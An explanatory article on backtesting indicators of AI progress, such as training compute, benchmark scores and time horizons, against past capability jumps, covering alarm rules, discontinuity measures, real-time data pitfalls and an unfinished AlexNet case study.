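# Backtesting AI Warning Indicators Against Past Capability Jumps

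## What counts as a warning indicator and a capability jump

A warning indicator is a measured quantity that people watch for signs that AI systems are about to become much more capable, or have just become so. People want such indicators because AI abilities that specialists thought were years away have sometimes arrived within months. *Beyond benchmarks*, an article from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that it would be ideal to have leading indicators if AI is about to enter a period of explosive growth. Backtesting can partly establish whether any existing indicator could give such notice. To backtest an indicator, one checks what it showed before and after each past episode of sudden progress and counts how often it would have helped. This requires definitions of an indicator, a warning and a jump, all of which leave more room for choice than one might expect.

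### Compute, benchmarks and time horizons

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Compute is an input to training, so it is only an indirect measure of a model's ability. It can give early warning because a developer must assemble the chips and run them for some time before there is a finished model to test.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, most often the percentage of correct answers. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that appeared in November 2024, is a plain example. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the best score on it went from 2% to 25% within months, with OpenAI's model o3. Benchmarks wear out, however. Most of them saturate within years or even months, meaning that the best models score so close to the ceiling that the test no longer separates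 them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by placing many benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that the score of model m on benchmark b follows

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b a slope for how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. The function σ is the S-shaped logistic curve, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the benchmark scores 50%. They fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which gave every model a single number. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a rescaled and regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

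A time horizon measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs. The research organisation METR, using mostly software tasks, finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, and its success rate falls as tasks get longer.

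These families of indicators are more correlated than their different units suggest. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) observe in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that time horizons and training compute both grew at constant rates over 2019–2025. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score predicts the logarithm of a model's time horizon well, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). Agreement between indicators is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. One guess, from the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, is that twenty benchmarks with the same trend might be worth about three independent data points.

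### Forewarning and detection

A list of things to watch becomes a warning system only when readers can agree on whether each sign has appeared. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay written after OpenAI had announced o3's scores but before it released the model, lists signs that would point to fast progress, including a public release of o3 that consistently impresses people, at least one more major step in reasoning models during 2025, and continued geometric growth in spending on data centres. The spending sign could almost be checked mechanically, but two careful readers could look back on the same year and disagree about whether the others had appeared.

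An alarm rule fixes in advance which value or change in an indicator counts as a warning. For example, Ho and colleagues fit two straight lines, joined at a breakpoint estimated from the data, to the capability scores of frontier models (those that set a record when they came out). If the slope after the breakpoint is more than twice the slope before it, it counts as an acceleration under their rule.

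An alarm is a forewarning if it comes before the jump and a detection if it comes after the jump has begun. Lead time is the interval from the alarm to the jump, so it is negative for a detection. For a jump on 1 September, an alarm on 1 March has a lead time of six months and an alarm on 1 November has a lead time of minus two months. A hit is a jump that an alarm preceded. A false alarm is an alarm that no jump followed within a stated period. Without a stated period, no alarm could ever be called false, because a jump might still come.

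Forewarning and detection are easy to confuse. Ho and colleagues tested their rule on synthetic data in which the pace of progress doubled at a known time. With moderate noise, the rule detected the change two to three months after it began. Epoch AI's plain-language summary, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, suggests that this could provide an "early warning signal" of rapid accelerations. In the terms above, it is a detection with a lead time of minus two to minus three months, so it gives no notice of the acceleration itself. It can still be early relative to the consequences, which seems to be what Epoch AI had in mind. The rule also gives false alarms. On synthetic series with no acceleration, it gave an alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of observation. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason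 to look closer, not as proof.

We should also expect benchmarks to produce more detections than forewarnings. If the jump is a leap in a benchmark score, that score can't provide a forewarning unless progress happens to speed up visibly before the leap. A forewarning normally has to come from another quantity that moves earlier, which is the main argument for watching compute.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, advises against treating indicators as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and saturated benchmarks meant to last for years, and policy did not change dramatically after any of these milestones. The review treats indicators as useful for structuring a continuing assessment and giving people a shared vocabulary. This is a reasonable argument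 against committing governments to automatic responses, but a weak one against fixing a rule for scoring an indicator, because without such a rule a backtest can nearly always find something that was rising before the event.

### Jumps in level and jumps in slope

A capability jump can take two forms. In a level jump, a single advance puts performance well above the earlier trend. In a slope jump, progress becomes faster and stays faster, even if no single advance stands out. Whether a jump appears also depends on the measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how language models became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, while overall performance improved steadily. This jump would have been visible in arithmetic scores but not in an aggregate index.

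AI Impacts, a research project that studies the future of AI partly through the history of other technologies, devised a measure for level jumps. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* converts the size of an advance into years of progress at the earlier pace and subtracts the time that really went by:

discontinuity in years = (new value − previous value) ÷ earlier yearly rate − years since the previous value

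In AI Impacts' example, a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and subtracting the five years that have passed gives a discontinuity of 95 years. By this measure, if nothing happens for a century and then a century's worth of expected progress arrives at once, the discontinuity is zero.

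AI Impacts calls a discontinuity "substantial" (elsewhere "moderate") if it delivers at least ten years of progress at the previous rate all at once, and "large" if it delivers at least a hundred. Even ten years is a very high threshold for AI. Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier models gained about 0.55 units a year on their scale, where OpenAI's GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. On that trend, a ten-year discontinuity would require a jump of at least 5.5 units, about five times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. An advance worth two extra years of progress would fall below the threshold but could still leave regulators badly unprepared, so the number of years is more informative than the label.

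The measure also misses slope jumps. Suppose a score has been rising by two points a year and begins to rise by four. Each yearly result then represents two years of progress at the old rate, so it shows a discontinuity of only one year. No single result ever comes near ten years, but after a decade the series is ten years ahead of the old trend. The AI Impacts results page (2015, last updated in 2021) therefore reports changes of pace separately. Book production went from doubling every 104 years to doubling every 43 shortly after the invention of the printing press. The record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year until a new material in 1987 brought a discontinuity of 140 years and a new pace of 5.7 kelvin a year, a jump in both level and slope. The natural test for slope jumps is to compare the slopes before and after, as the rule of Ho and colleagues does.

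### How the scale changes the verdict

On an invented benchmark, the best score is 60% in year 0, 68% in year 4 and 84% in year 5. It rose two points a year over the first four years and 16 points in the fifth, so the discontinuity is 16 ÷ 2 − 1 = 7 years, which is below the ten-year threshold. One could equally well measure the same test results by the logarithm or reciprocal of the error rate, which fell from 40% to 32% to 16%.

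| Scale | Year 0 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Earlier change per year | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, in percent | 60 | 68 | 84 | +2 | 7 years |
| Natural logarithm of the error percentage | 3.69 | 3.47 | 2.77 | −0.056 | 11.4 years |
| Reciprocal of the error rate | 2.5 | 3.125 | 6.25 | +0.156 | 19 years |

Each scale has a sensible meaning. The plain score counts additional correct answers, the logarithm tracks the factor by which errors shrink, and the reciprocal is the average number of questions per mistake. Year 5 is a substantial discontinuity on only two of the three. Sometimes the choice of scale doesn't affect the result. For AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012, AI Impacts found a discontinuity of less than ten years on all three.

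Games add another scale, the Elo rating, which chess uses to turn results between players into a number. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score 64% of the game points between them. In *Singularity Skepticism 3*, a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten pointed out that exponentiating every Elo rating gives a second system that predicts exactly the same results. Progress that looks linear in Elo looks exponential in the second system. Suppose a program gains 200 Elo points over four years and another 300 in the fifth. In Elo, the discontinuity is 300 ÷ 50 − 1 = 5 years. Replacing each rating R with 10^(R/400) and again drawing a straight-line trend gives a discontinuity of about 26 years.

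Fitting an exponential trend to the converted ratings, though, brings the answer back to five, so choosing a scale is much the same decision as choosing the shape of the trend. That decision can greatly change the results, as it does for the size of warships. With the usual linear or exponential trends, AI Impacts counted eleven discontinuities of ten to a hundred years in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest ships between 1637 and 1876, and six in their displacement. With a hyperbolic trend, which grows ever faster as it approaches a fixed date, it found no discontinuity of more than ten years in either. The same change of trend reduced the steamship Great Eastern's lead over the trend from about 400 years to 11 or 13.

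The size of a discontinuity also depends on the length of the earlier trend. Suppose someone finds an old result for the invented benchmark, a score of 56% ten years before year 0. The average pace is then 12 points in 14 years, and the raw-score discontinuity in year 5 rises from 7 years to nearly 18. The land speed record shows the same effect. AI Impacts found no discontinuity above ten years when it measured against one straight line through the whole history, but found discontinuities of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years when it divided that history into several straight-line periods. Its researchers decided by judgement where a trend began. They tried to limit the problem by marking as "robust" only those advances that clearly departed from a well-established trend, which reduced the count from 88 discontinuities across 38 measures to 20.

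AI Impacts leaves out cases with fewer than two earlier data points, because they have no trend to depart from. This is a problem for AI, since many of the most striking leaps are on new tests. FrontierMath was only months old when its best score rose from 2% to 25%, so nobody could say how many years of ordinary progress the leap represented.

### General capability has no natural scale

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a broader problem than which scale to use for one task. It argues that AI capability has no scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of extra heat in everyday measurement. Without such a scale, we can't say that progress was a big leap or that it is speeding up. A score reflects whatever the test measures, which in turn reflects only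 loosely what people care about, and each of these links can stretch some gaps between models and shrink others. A higher score is still usually a fair sign of a better model, but the size of the gap doesn't show how much better it is.

The objection also applies to a combined index. In Ho and colleagues' equation, the logistic curve (with a slope of 1) makes a rise from 27% to 50% count as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% count as two. Time horizons have real units, but their interpretation is also contestable. In a footnote to the essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis points out that if horizons double every six months, the growth of the last seven months always exceeds all earlier growth. Anyone who takes capability to be proportional to the horizon has to believe this of capability in every seven-month period, which is hard to accept. On a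 logarithmic scale, the same series is a straight line with no jump. Lewis considers economic figures such as revenue perhaps the least bad summary, but grants that they lag and may be of little use for early warning.

*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* makes a similar argument about ordinary benchmarks but is less critical of time horizons and Elo. Its example is a sudden gain of 20 percentage points on a 300-problem version of FrontierMath. The gain might come from a real acceleration in mathematical ability, or from one new skill that happened to make 60 similar problems solvable. Readers can't tell which from the score alone.

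Few of the people who build these measures seem to dispute the basic point, and one commenter on Lewis's essay wrote that practically everyone who works on them agrees with it. People disagree about how much follows from it. Another commenter recommended asking narrower questions, such as how likely a system is to finish a problem that takes a skilled person a week, and designing tests to answer them. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* doubted that the exact shape of a curve matters for most purposes.

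Whether the objection matters for a backtest depends on the alarm rule. A rule such as "alarm when the best score passes 50%" gives the same date on every scale that keeps the models in the same order, so the objection hardly affects it. A rule that compares slopes or counts years of progress can give a different result on a different scale, but it is still testable if the scale is stated beforehand. One can then check whether a given series, scale and rule would have produced an alarm on a particular date, whether or not the scale measures intelligence. However, one can't conclude from the result that the pace of capability progress itself doubled.

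### Dating a jump

Measuring lead time requires a date for the jump, and most advances have several possible dates. A laboratory might get a result in January, publish it in April and release the system to the public in July, with wide adoption the following January. An alarm on 1 June would come five months after the internal result and two months after publication, but one month before the public release and seven months before wide adoption. Whether it counts as a detection or a forewarning therefore depends on the date chosen. This situation is fairly common. The essay on indicators for AGI timelines dates from the interval between o3's published scores and its public release, and any alarm in that interval would have been late by the first date and early by the second.

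Dating a capability jump later makes an indicator look better, because it lengthens the lead time. AI Impacts, for instance, dates an advance to 2015 if it knows only that the advance happened between 2010 and 2015. This convention is harmless for measuring discontinuities, but it would tend to overstate how early an indicator gave warning.

All the cases below are dated by first public disclosure, meaning the first paper, announcement or public demonstration that made the result known outside the organisation that produced it. Outsiders often learn the internal date late or never, and release and adoption depend on commercial decisions that have little to do with when the capability came into existence. The drawback is that an alarm between the internal result and its disclosure counts as a forewarning, even though it forewarned only the public and the developer already had the system. A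 slope jump has no single announcement, so its date is that of the first publicly disclosed result on the steeper trend. Uncertainty about where that trend begins, which is considerable for the acceleration of 2024, makes the lead time uncertain too.

### The choice of cases

The backtest uses six episodes: AlexNet in 2012, the Go program AlphaGo in 2015 and 2016, the language model GPT-3 in 2020, the rise in mathematics scores in 2022, the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025, and the frontier models of 2026. People regularly cite these episodes as evidence that AI progress comes suddenly, and each has publicly available figures or forecasts from before the event that can be used to test an indicator. The episodes cover quite different abilities and include candidates for both level jumps and slope jumps. Part of the backtest is to determine whether each one really was a jump.

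These six surprises are all well remembered, so they are skewed towards large jumps. AI Impacts had the same problem when it collected technologies that might have advanced discontinuously. It started from about ninety suggestions and warned that, as a result, its collection was probably heavily skewed towards large discontinuities. The six surprises also can't show how many alarms an indicator would have given in the quiet years between them.

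## How to test an indicator using only the data available at the time

In a fair backtest, the analyst makes a forecast as of a date before the jump, using only the data and choices available then. Statisticians call this a pseudo-out-of-sample test. It is "out of sample" because the analyst scores the forecast on data not used to make it, and "pseudo" because those data already exist when the analyst runs the test.

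### The procedure

1. Fix the indicator and the alarm rule, along with what will count as a jump and how long after an alarm the jump may come.
2. Choose a past date to stand at, the forecast date.
3. Restrict the data to the vintage of that date, meaning the figures that people had published by then, as they stood then.
4. Fit the trend or model to those data alone.
5. Forecast the next period, and note whether the alarm rule gives a warning.
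6. Score the forecast and the alarm against what happened.
7. Move the forecast date forward and repeat from step 3.

An analyst who waits until step 6 to choose the alarm rule has used the outcome to choose it, and filtering the data by date in step 3 cannot correct for that.

Step 4 doesn't specify how much past data to use. An expanding window includes all data from the start of the series to the forecast date, while a rolling window includes only the most recent data, over a fixed length of time. Expanding windows give steadier estimates as long as the pace of progress is constant. Rolling windows adapt faster when the pace changes, but their estimates are more sensitive to noise because they use fewer data points. There are so few frontier AI models that a rolling window may include only a handful.

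The table applies both windows to an invented benchmark on which the best score was 20, 24 and 28 points in years 1 to 3. Each forecast is a straight line through the scores in the window, extended by one year. The last column repeats the latest known score.

| Year | Actual score | Expanding window | Rolling window of three years | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 28 |
| 5 | 44 | 36 | 36 | 32 |
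| 6 | 56 | 46.4 | 50.7 | 44 |
| RMSE | | 7.2 | 5.6 | 10.1 |

The bottom row gives the root-mean-square error (RMSE), the usual summary of how far a set of forecasts missed:

RMSE = √[ (1/n) × Σ (forecast − actual)² ]

Here n is the number of forecasts, and Σ means adding up the squared misses over all forecasts. The result is in the same units as the score. Because the misses are squared, one miss of ten points counts as much as four misses of five points.

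An RMSE of 7.2 points would be terrible on a benchmark whose scores hardly change, but it might be excellent on one whose scores vary widely. A backtest therefore needs to compare the indicator's error with that of a naive forecast made without the indicator. The simplest naive forecast is "no change". For AI, where everyone expects some improvement, a continuation of the existing trend is usually a fairer comparison, because an indicator that predicts no better than the trend adds nothing to it.

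In the invented series, both windows comfortably beat the no-change forecast. But in year 5, when the jump came, both forecast 36 and the result was 44. The rolling window has the lower RMSE only because it caught up faster afterwards. A method can therefore have the lowest RMSE of those tested and still give no warning of a jump.

### The precedent of the leading index

Economists have had to keep track of which data were available when, more than most researchers, because governments keep revising economic statistics. Robertson and Tallman (1998) describe a typical case in *Data Vintages and Measuring Forecast Model Performance*. On 31 July 1998, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis published new estimates that raised average growth for 1995 to 1997 from 2.9% to 3.3%. Anyone who backtests a June 1998 forecast with the July figures is using numbers that did not exist in June.

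The best-known test of this problem concerns the US composite index of leading economic indicators, a weighted average of series that tend to turn before the economy as a whole does, such as building permits, share prices and new claims for unemployment insurance. It is about as close as economics comes to a warning indicator for jumps. Earlier evaluations had used the revised index. In *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index*, Diebold and Rudebusch (1991) used the provisional and partly revised figures available to forecasters at the time, re-estimating the forecasting equation for each new period. They found a "substantial deterioration" in performance. Heij, van Dijk and Groenen (2009) describe the result more strongly in *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Real-Time Data*. With revised data, the index helped substantially in forecasting industrial production, but in real time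 its usefulness disappeared completely. In many cases, a simple autoregressive model, which forecasts production from its own recent values, did best.

Diebold and Rudebusch suspected that the index's makers were partly responsible. The makers had changed its components and weights over the years, perhaps to fit past recessions, in which case the revised index was built using knowledge of the recessions it was supposed to predict. McGuckin and Ozyildirim (2003), in *Real-Time Tests of the Leading Economic Index*, dispute this explanation. They worked at the Conference Board, which publishes the index, and attribute most of the changes to discontinued series, better statistics and new research. In their own tests, the index improved real-time forecasts of a broad measure of current economic activity, even when its composition was allowed to vary. But they don't rule out overfitting. They also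 report that the 1996 revision removed two false signals from the index's history, which makes its past record look better than it was, whatever the reason for the revision.

The later evidence is mixed. Heij and colleagues repeated the exercise for 1989 to 2009, using a rolling ten-year window in case the structure of the economy had changed. This time the index improved real-time forecasts of industrial production, reducing the mean squared error (the square of the RMSE) by 10–15%. One possible reason is that revisions to the production figures had become smaller. However, Heij and colleagues found no real-time gain for the broad measure that McGuckin and Ozyildirim had used. They suggest that a positive result the two published with Victor Zarnowitz in 2007 may have come from data that no forecaster had at the time. Since even specialists in real-time testing can disagree about whether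 a test used future data, non-specialists working with AI benchmark scores should be careful.

The economists' results also support the lesson of the invented benchmark. Heij and colleagues forecast recessions as well as growth rates. Several of their methods forecast ordinary growth reasonably well, but all of them missed the 2001 recession and the early stage of the 2008 recession.

Robertson and Tallman list four conditions for a real-time test, which they take from the economists Ray Fair and Robert Shiller:

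- The analyst must forecast any future inputs rather than look them up. A forecast of next year's scores can't use next year's actual training compute.
- The analyst must estimate the model's coefficients only from data up to the forecast date.
- The analyst must choose the form of the model only from data up to that date.
- The data must be of the vintage that existed then.

According to Robertson and Tallman, nearly every published test met the first two requirements, a surprising number ignored the third, and almost none met the fourth. They call a test that uses the original data vintages "real-time" and one that applies date filters to today's data "pseudo real-time".

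Robertson and Tallman also criticize Diebold and Rudebusch for using the data available at the time for the index but fully revised figures for industrial production. Diebold and Rudebusch defended this choice because they wanted to know how well the index forecast actual production, which the final figures measure most closely. Robertson and Tallman reply that nobody judges a forecaster by figures that arrive up to twenty years later. For capability jumps, it seems sensible to test an alarm on the scores as first published, since those are all anyone will have when the alarm is needed. The corrected scores can then be used to decide whether a jump really occurred, because they are better evidence of that.

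### What leaks through a date filter

AI datasets usually give a release date for each model, which makes it easy to delete every model released after the forecast date. This only partly recreates the data available at the time, because it leaves in any information about earlier models that was learned after that date.

Much of that knowledge comes from tests that people ran years later. METR's time horizon series starts with GPT-2, from February 2019, but METR only introduced the measure in 2025, so nobody could have tracked it in 2022. Similarly, a version of the small language model Vicuna has a listed release date of March 2023 and a score on MMLU-Pro, a demanding test of knowledge and reasoning that appeared in 2024. Keeping only models released by December 2023 would leave that score in the data, though nobody could have known it then.

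Scores also change after publication. One public leaderboard dataset from 2024 lists Qwen2-72B at 38% on a set of hard mathematics problems, and its successor Qwen2.5-72B at 1%. That looks more like a marking failure than a loss of ability, and correcting it would change the recent values in the series. Combined indices can change even without corrections. Ho and colleagues' method fits all models and benchmarks together, so results from 2025 can change the capability score of a model from 2023. An Elo rating likewise depends on the pool of opponents, which keeps growing. Outsiders may have no figure for a model's training compute until somebody estimates it.

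Later knowledge can also leak into a backtest, less obviously, through the form of the model. An analyst who fits an S-curve to benchmark scores up to 2022 because S-curves turned out to fit well by 2025 breaks Fair and Shiller's third condition, even if every data point dates from 2022 or earlier. The choice of indicator can leak later knowledge in the same way, because anyone running a backtest in 2026 already knows that training compute turned out to matter.

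*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found that having a language model make the forecasts, with an instruction to ignore everything after a certain date, does not solve this problem. The study tested nine models on 470 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. If the instruction had worked, each model would have done equally well on questions resolved before and after the end of its training knowledge.

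An analyst can fix some of these leaks by taking scores from the papers and archived leaderboards of the time, and by using the simplest form of trend that people were already using. But there is no original vintage of an indicator that was invented later. A backtest can still show that such an indicator would have given warning if it had existed, which is a reason to watch it now, but it can't show that anyone at the time could have been warned.

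### A backtest of benchmark forecasts

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran one of the more careful backtests in AI. They took 38 language models from a public leaderboard, with listed release dates between March 2023 and September 2024, and tried to predict their scores on six benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. They sorted the models by date into four groups of nearly equal size and used an expanding window with three splits. They fitted on the first group and tested on the second, then fitted on the first two and tested on the third, and finally fitted on the first three and tested on the fourth.

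They began by comparing four quantities from which one might predict a benchmark score:

- **The first principal component of benchmark scores.** This is the single weighted combination of a model's scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. When they predicted one benchmark, they left it out of the combination.
- **Elo.** The website Chatbot Arena shows people answers from two models, asks which they prefer, and turns the votes into ratings.
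- **Log compute.** This is the logarithm of training compute, adjusted so that models trained with different mixes of size and data are comparable.
- **Release date.**

For each quantity, they fitted an S-shaped curve to predict the benchmark score from it. With scores running from 0 to 1, the root-mean-square error (RMSE) on the test data was 0.068 (about seven percentage points) for the principal component, 0.080 for Elo, 0.102 for log compute and 0.146 for release date.

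This ranking doesn't show which quantities would give the best warning, because Pimpale and colleagues knew the value of each quantity for the models they were predicting. Nobody can know a model's principal component or Elo until the model exists and people have tested it, so the two most accurate quantities give no notice before release. Compute and dates can in principle be known or projected earlier, but they were less accurate.

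In a further test, closer to real forecasting, Pimpale and colleagues predicted the scores of frontier models from compute or release date alone, either directly or through an intermediate measure. For example, the route from date to Elo to benchmark fits a straight line to the rise in Elo over time, then an S-curve from Elo to the benchmark score. The test RMSEs were as follows.

| Intermediate measure | Starting from log compute | Starting from release date |
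|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| First principal component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The best route started from the release date, which amounts to predicting that models improve steadily with time. This is only weak evidence against using compute for early warning, because there were few frontier models to test on, some test windows covered only two months, and Pimpale and colleagues warn that the errors are noisy. Their data also include scores that were not available at the time, since many of the models from 2023 were scored on benchmarks that appeared later. In Robertson and Tallman's terms, this makes the test pseudo real-time.

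The comparison also lacks a no-change forecast, and the published data suggest that this matters. Among the 38 models, the best score on MMLU-Pro was 0.54 in June 2024 and 0.56 in September, so a no-change forecast would have been off by only 0.02. On the hard mathematics problems, the best score was 0.07 until April 2024, then rose to 0.25 and, by June, to 0.38. A no-change forecast made in March for June would have been off by 0.31. A warning system is meant to catch sudden rises like this one, but an RMSE averaged over splits and benchmarks doesn't show whether any of the methods would have forecast it.

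Pimpale and colleagues tested how well they could predict scores. They wanted a method good enough to forecast the performance of AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks by themselves. They didn't set an alarm rule or define a jump, and didn't claim to, so they couldn't count hits or false alarms.

For that they chose the route from date to Elo to benchmark. It had come second in the backtest, but it needs only figures that are public for most frontier models, whereas developers now seldom disclose training compute. They made two kinds of forecast. The low-elicitation forecast assumes a simple, uniform set of tools and instructions around the model, while the high-elicitation forecast uses the best publicly reported results. The difference can be very large: on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in their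 simple set-up and 62% in the best public one. For January 2026 they forecast:

| Benchmark | Low elicitation | High elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering; 1 = expert baseline) | 0.73 | no forecast |

The best systems were forecast to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. For a score of 1 on RE-Bench, the interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is wide enough to fit almost any view of AI progress.

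January 2026 has passed, so these forecasts can now be scored, if each is compared with results from the same kind of set-up. The backtest is a poor guide to their accuracy because it covered windows of months, while the forecasts looked almost a year ahead. Nearly all the data also predated reasoning models, which use extra computation to work through a problem, and Pimpale and colleagues warned that progress might therefore be faster than they forecast. Scoring the forecasts would be worthwhile whatever the result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* counts the shortage of forecasts with known outcomes among the field's main weaknesses.

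According to Pimpale and colleagues, David Owen's *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024) found that training compute predicts the aggregate score on BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, but not the scores on individual tasks. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), found that a single principal component explains about 80% of the variation in benchmark scores. However, their method needs results from a new family of models before it can predict how that family will perform. Owen's result is the bigger problem for early warning, because many of the surprises people remember were sudden gains in a single skill.

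### Growth curves without a held-out test

A prominent dispute about where AI progress is heading lacks even this imperfect kind of test. METR fitted an exponential curve to the time horizons of frontier models. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's figures for 15 such models, which put the inflection point, after which growth slows, at 6 June 2025. The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

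That result isn't decisive, because Ge and colleagues measured both errors in-sample, on the same models they had used to fit the curves. A more flexible curve can fit the noise in 15 data points more closely without predicting the sixteenth any better. The measure of error also favours the S-curve. Ge and colleagues chose its parameters to minimise the squared error in the horizon itself, whereas METR minimised the error in the logarithm of the horizon, which gives the longest horizons much less weight. Ge and colleagues acknowledge both problems and point out that METR's evaluation is in-sample too. Their stated aim is only to show that a plateau is plausible.

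They call the limitation inevitable with so little data. A rough held-out test does seem possible, since ten of the 15 models came out before 2025 and five during it. One could fit each curve to the ten and score it on the five. But the result might not be very informative, because it is very hard to estimate an S-curve's ceiling from its early data. Ge and colleagues' fuller model, which multiplies one S-curve for basic ability by another for reasoning, also gives nearly the same projections as METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. Only models released after that date can help much in showing which forecasts are more accurate.

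## AlexNet, 2012: two years of ImageNet error rates

In October 2012, a neural network now known as AlexNet won the main annual image-recognition contest by almost ten percentage points. Alex Krizhevsky built it with Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto. Within a year or two, most computer-vision researchers had switched to neural networks. The main difficulty for a backtest is that the contest had taken place only twice before.

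### The contest and its measure

ImageNet is a collection of over 14 million photographs sorted into categories. From 2010, its organisers ran a yearly contest on a subset with 1,000 categories. Teams trained their programs on about 1.2 million labelled images and then classified 100,000 test images (150,000 in 2010). *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the contest in detail.

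In the ImageNet contest, a program could make five guesses for each test image, and the organisers counted it as wrong only if none was the correct category. Its top-5 error is the share of images it got wrong. The rules allowed five guesses so that a program would not lose points for also naming the dog in a photograph of a dog on a sofa labelled only "sofa". Random guessing would give a top-5 error of 99.5%.

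| Year | Winner | Winner's top-5 error | Next team's top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC-UIUC | 28.2% | 33.6% |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% | 31.0% |
| 2012 | SuperVision (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 26.2% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 7.3% |

### A forecast from two scores

An observer on 1 September 2012 had only the first two rows of the table. The 2011 results had been public since ImageNet released them on 26 October of that year, and the 2012 contest was not yet accepting entries. A straight line through the two winning scores gives a forecast for 2012 of

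25.8 − (28.2 − 25.8) = 23.4%

AlexNet's error rate was 16.4%, 7.0 points lower. A second version, also trained on ImageNet pictures outside the contest's training set, reached 15.3%.

The runner-up's error rate of 26.2% was 2.8 points worse than the straight-line forecast and 0.4 points worse than the previous year's winning score. Without the Toronto team's entry, a forecast of no change would have been more accurate than the straight line. The rest of the field therefore showed no sign that progress was speeding up.

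The yearly scores are not quite comparable, because the organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011 and another 90 in 2012, adding many dog breeds in the second change. The 2012 test may have been harder. The 2011 winners, by then working with the French institute INRIA, reported on ImageNet's 2012 results page that better training had improved their results by about 2%, yet their error rose from 25.8% to 27.1%.

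A comparison on one unchanged test avoids this problem. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) also reports results on the 2010 test images. The best contest entry of 2010 had an error rate of 28.2%, the best result published since then was 25.7%, and the new network reached 17.0% (the abstract in the conference proceedings gives 18.9%). A straight line through the first two figures would have predicted 23.2%. The surprise was therefore about as large on a fixed test, so the changes of category don't explain it.

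### Three, four or six years of progress

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* (2020) applies the years-of-progress measure to the error rate, its logarithm and its reciprocal. AI Impacts considers the last two more plausible as straight lines, since going from 50% wrong to 49% should be easier than halving an error of 2%. The published results are 3, 4 and 6 years, and the winning scores reproduce them (the extra years are the ratio minus one):

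| Scale | Change, 2010 to 2011 | Change, 2011 to 2012 | Ratio | Extra years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, in percentage points | −2.4 | −9.4 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Logarithm (base 2) of the error | −0.128 | −0.654 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Reciprocal of the error | +0.330 | +2.222 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

The choice of scale hardly affects the forecast, which is 23.4%, 23.6% or 23.8%. But it can double the measured size of the jump, because dividing by a small earlier change magnifies small differences. With the 15.3% version instead, the jump is 3.4, 4.9 or 7.1 years.

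All of these are below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but on the raw scale no result could have reached it. Because the last score was a year old, a ten-year discontinuity required eleven years of progress at once, or 26.4 points, and only 25.8 points of error remained. To reach the threshold, the winner would have needed an error of about 9.7% on the logarithmic scale or about 13.3% on the reciprocal scale. Falling below the threshold is therefore weak evidence that AlexNet was an ordinary advance.

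### Why two points can't set a threshold

An alarm rule for this series would be something like "alarm if the winning error is more than so many points below the forecast". To choose the number, one needs to know how far winning scores normally stray from the trend. The usual estimate is

s² = Σ (score − fitted line)² ÷ (n − 2)

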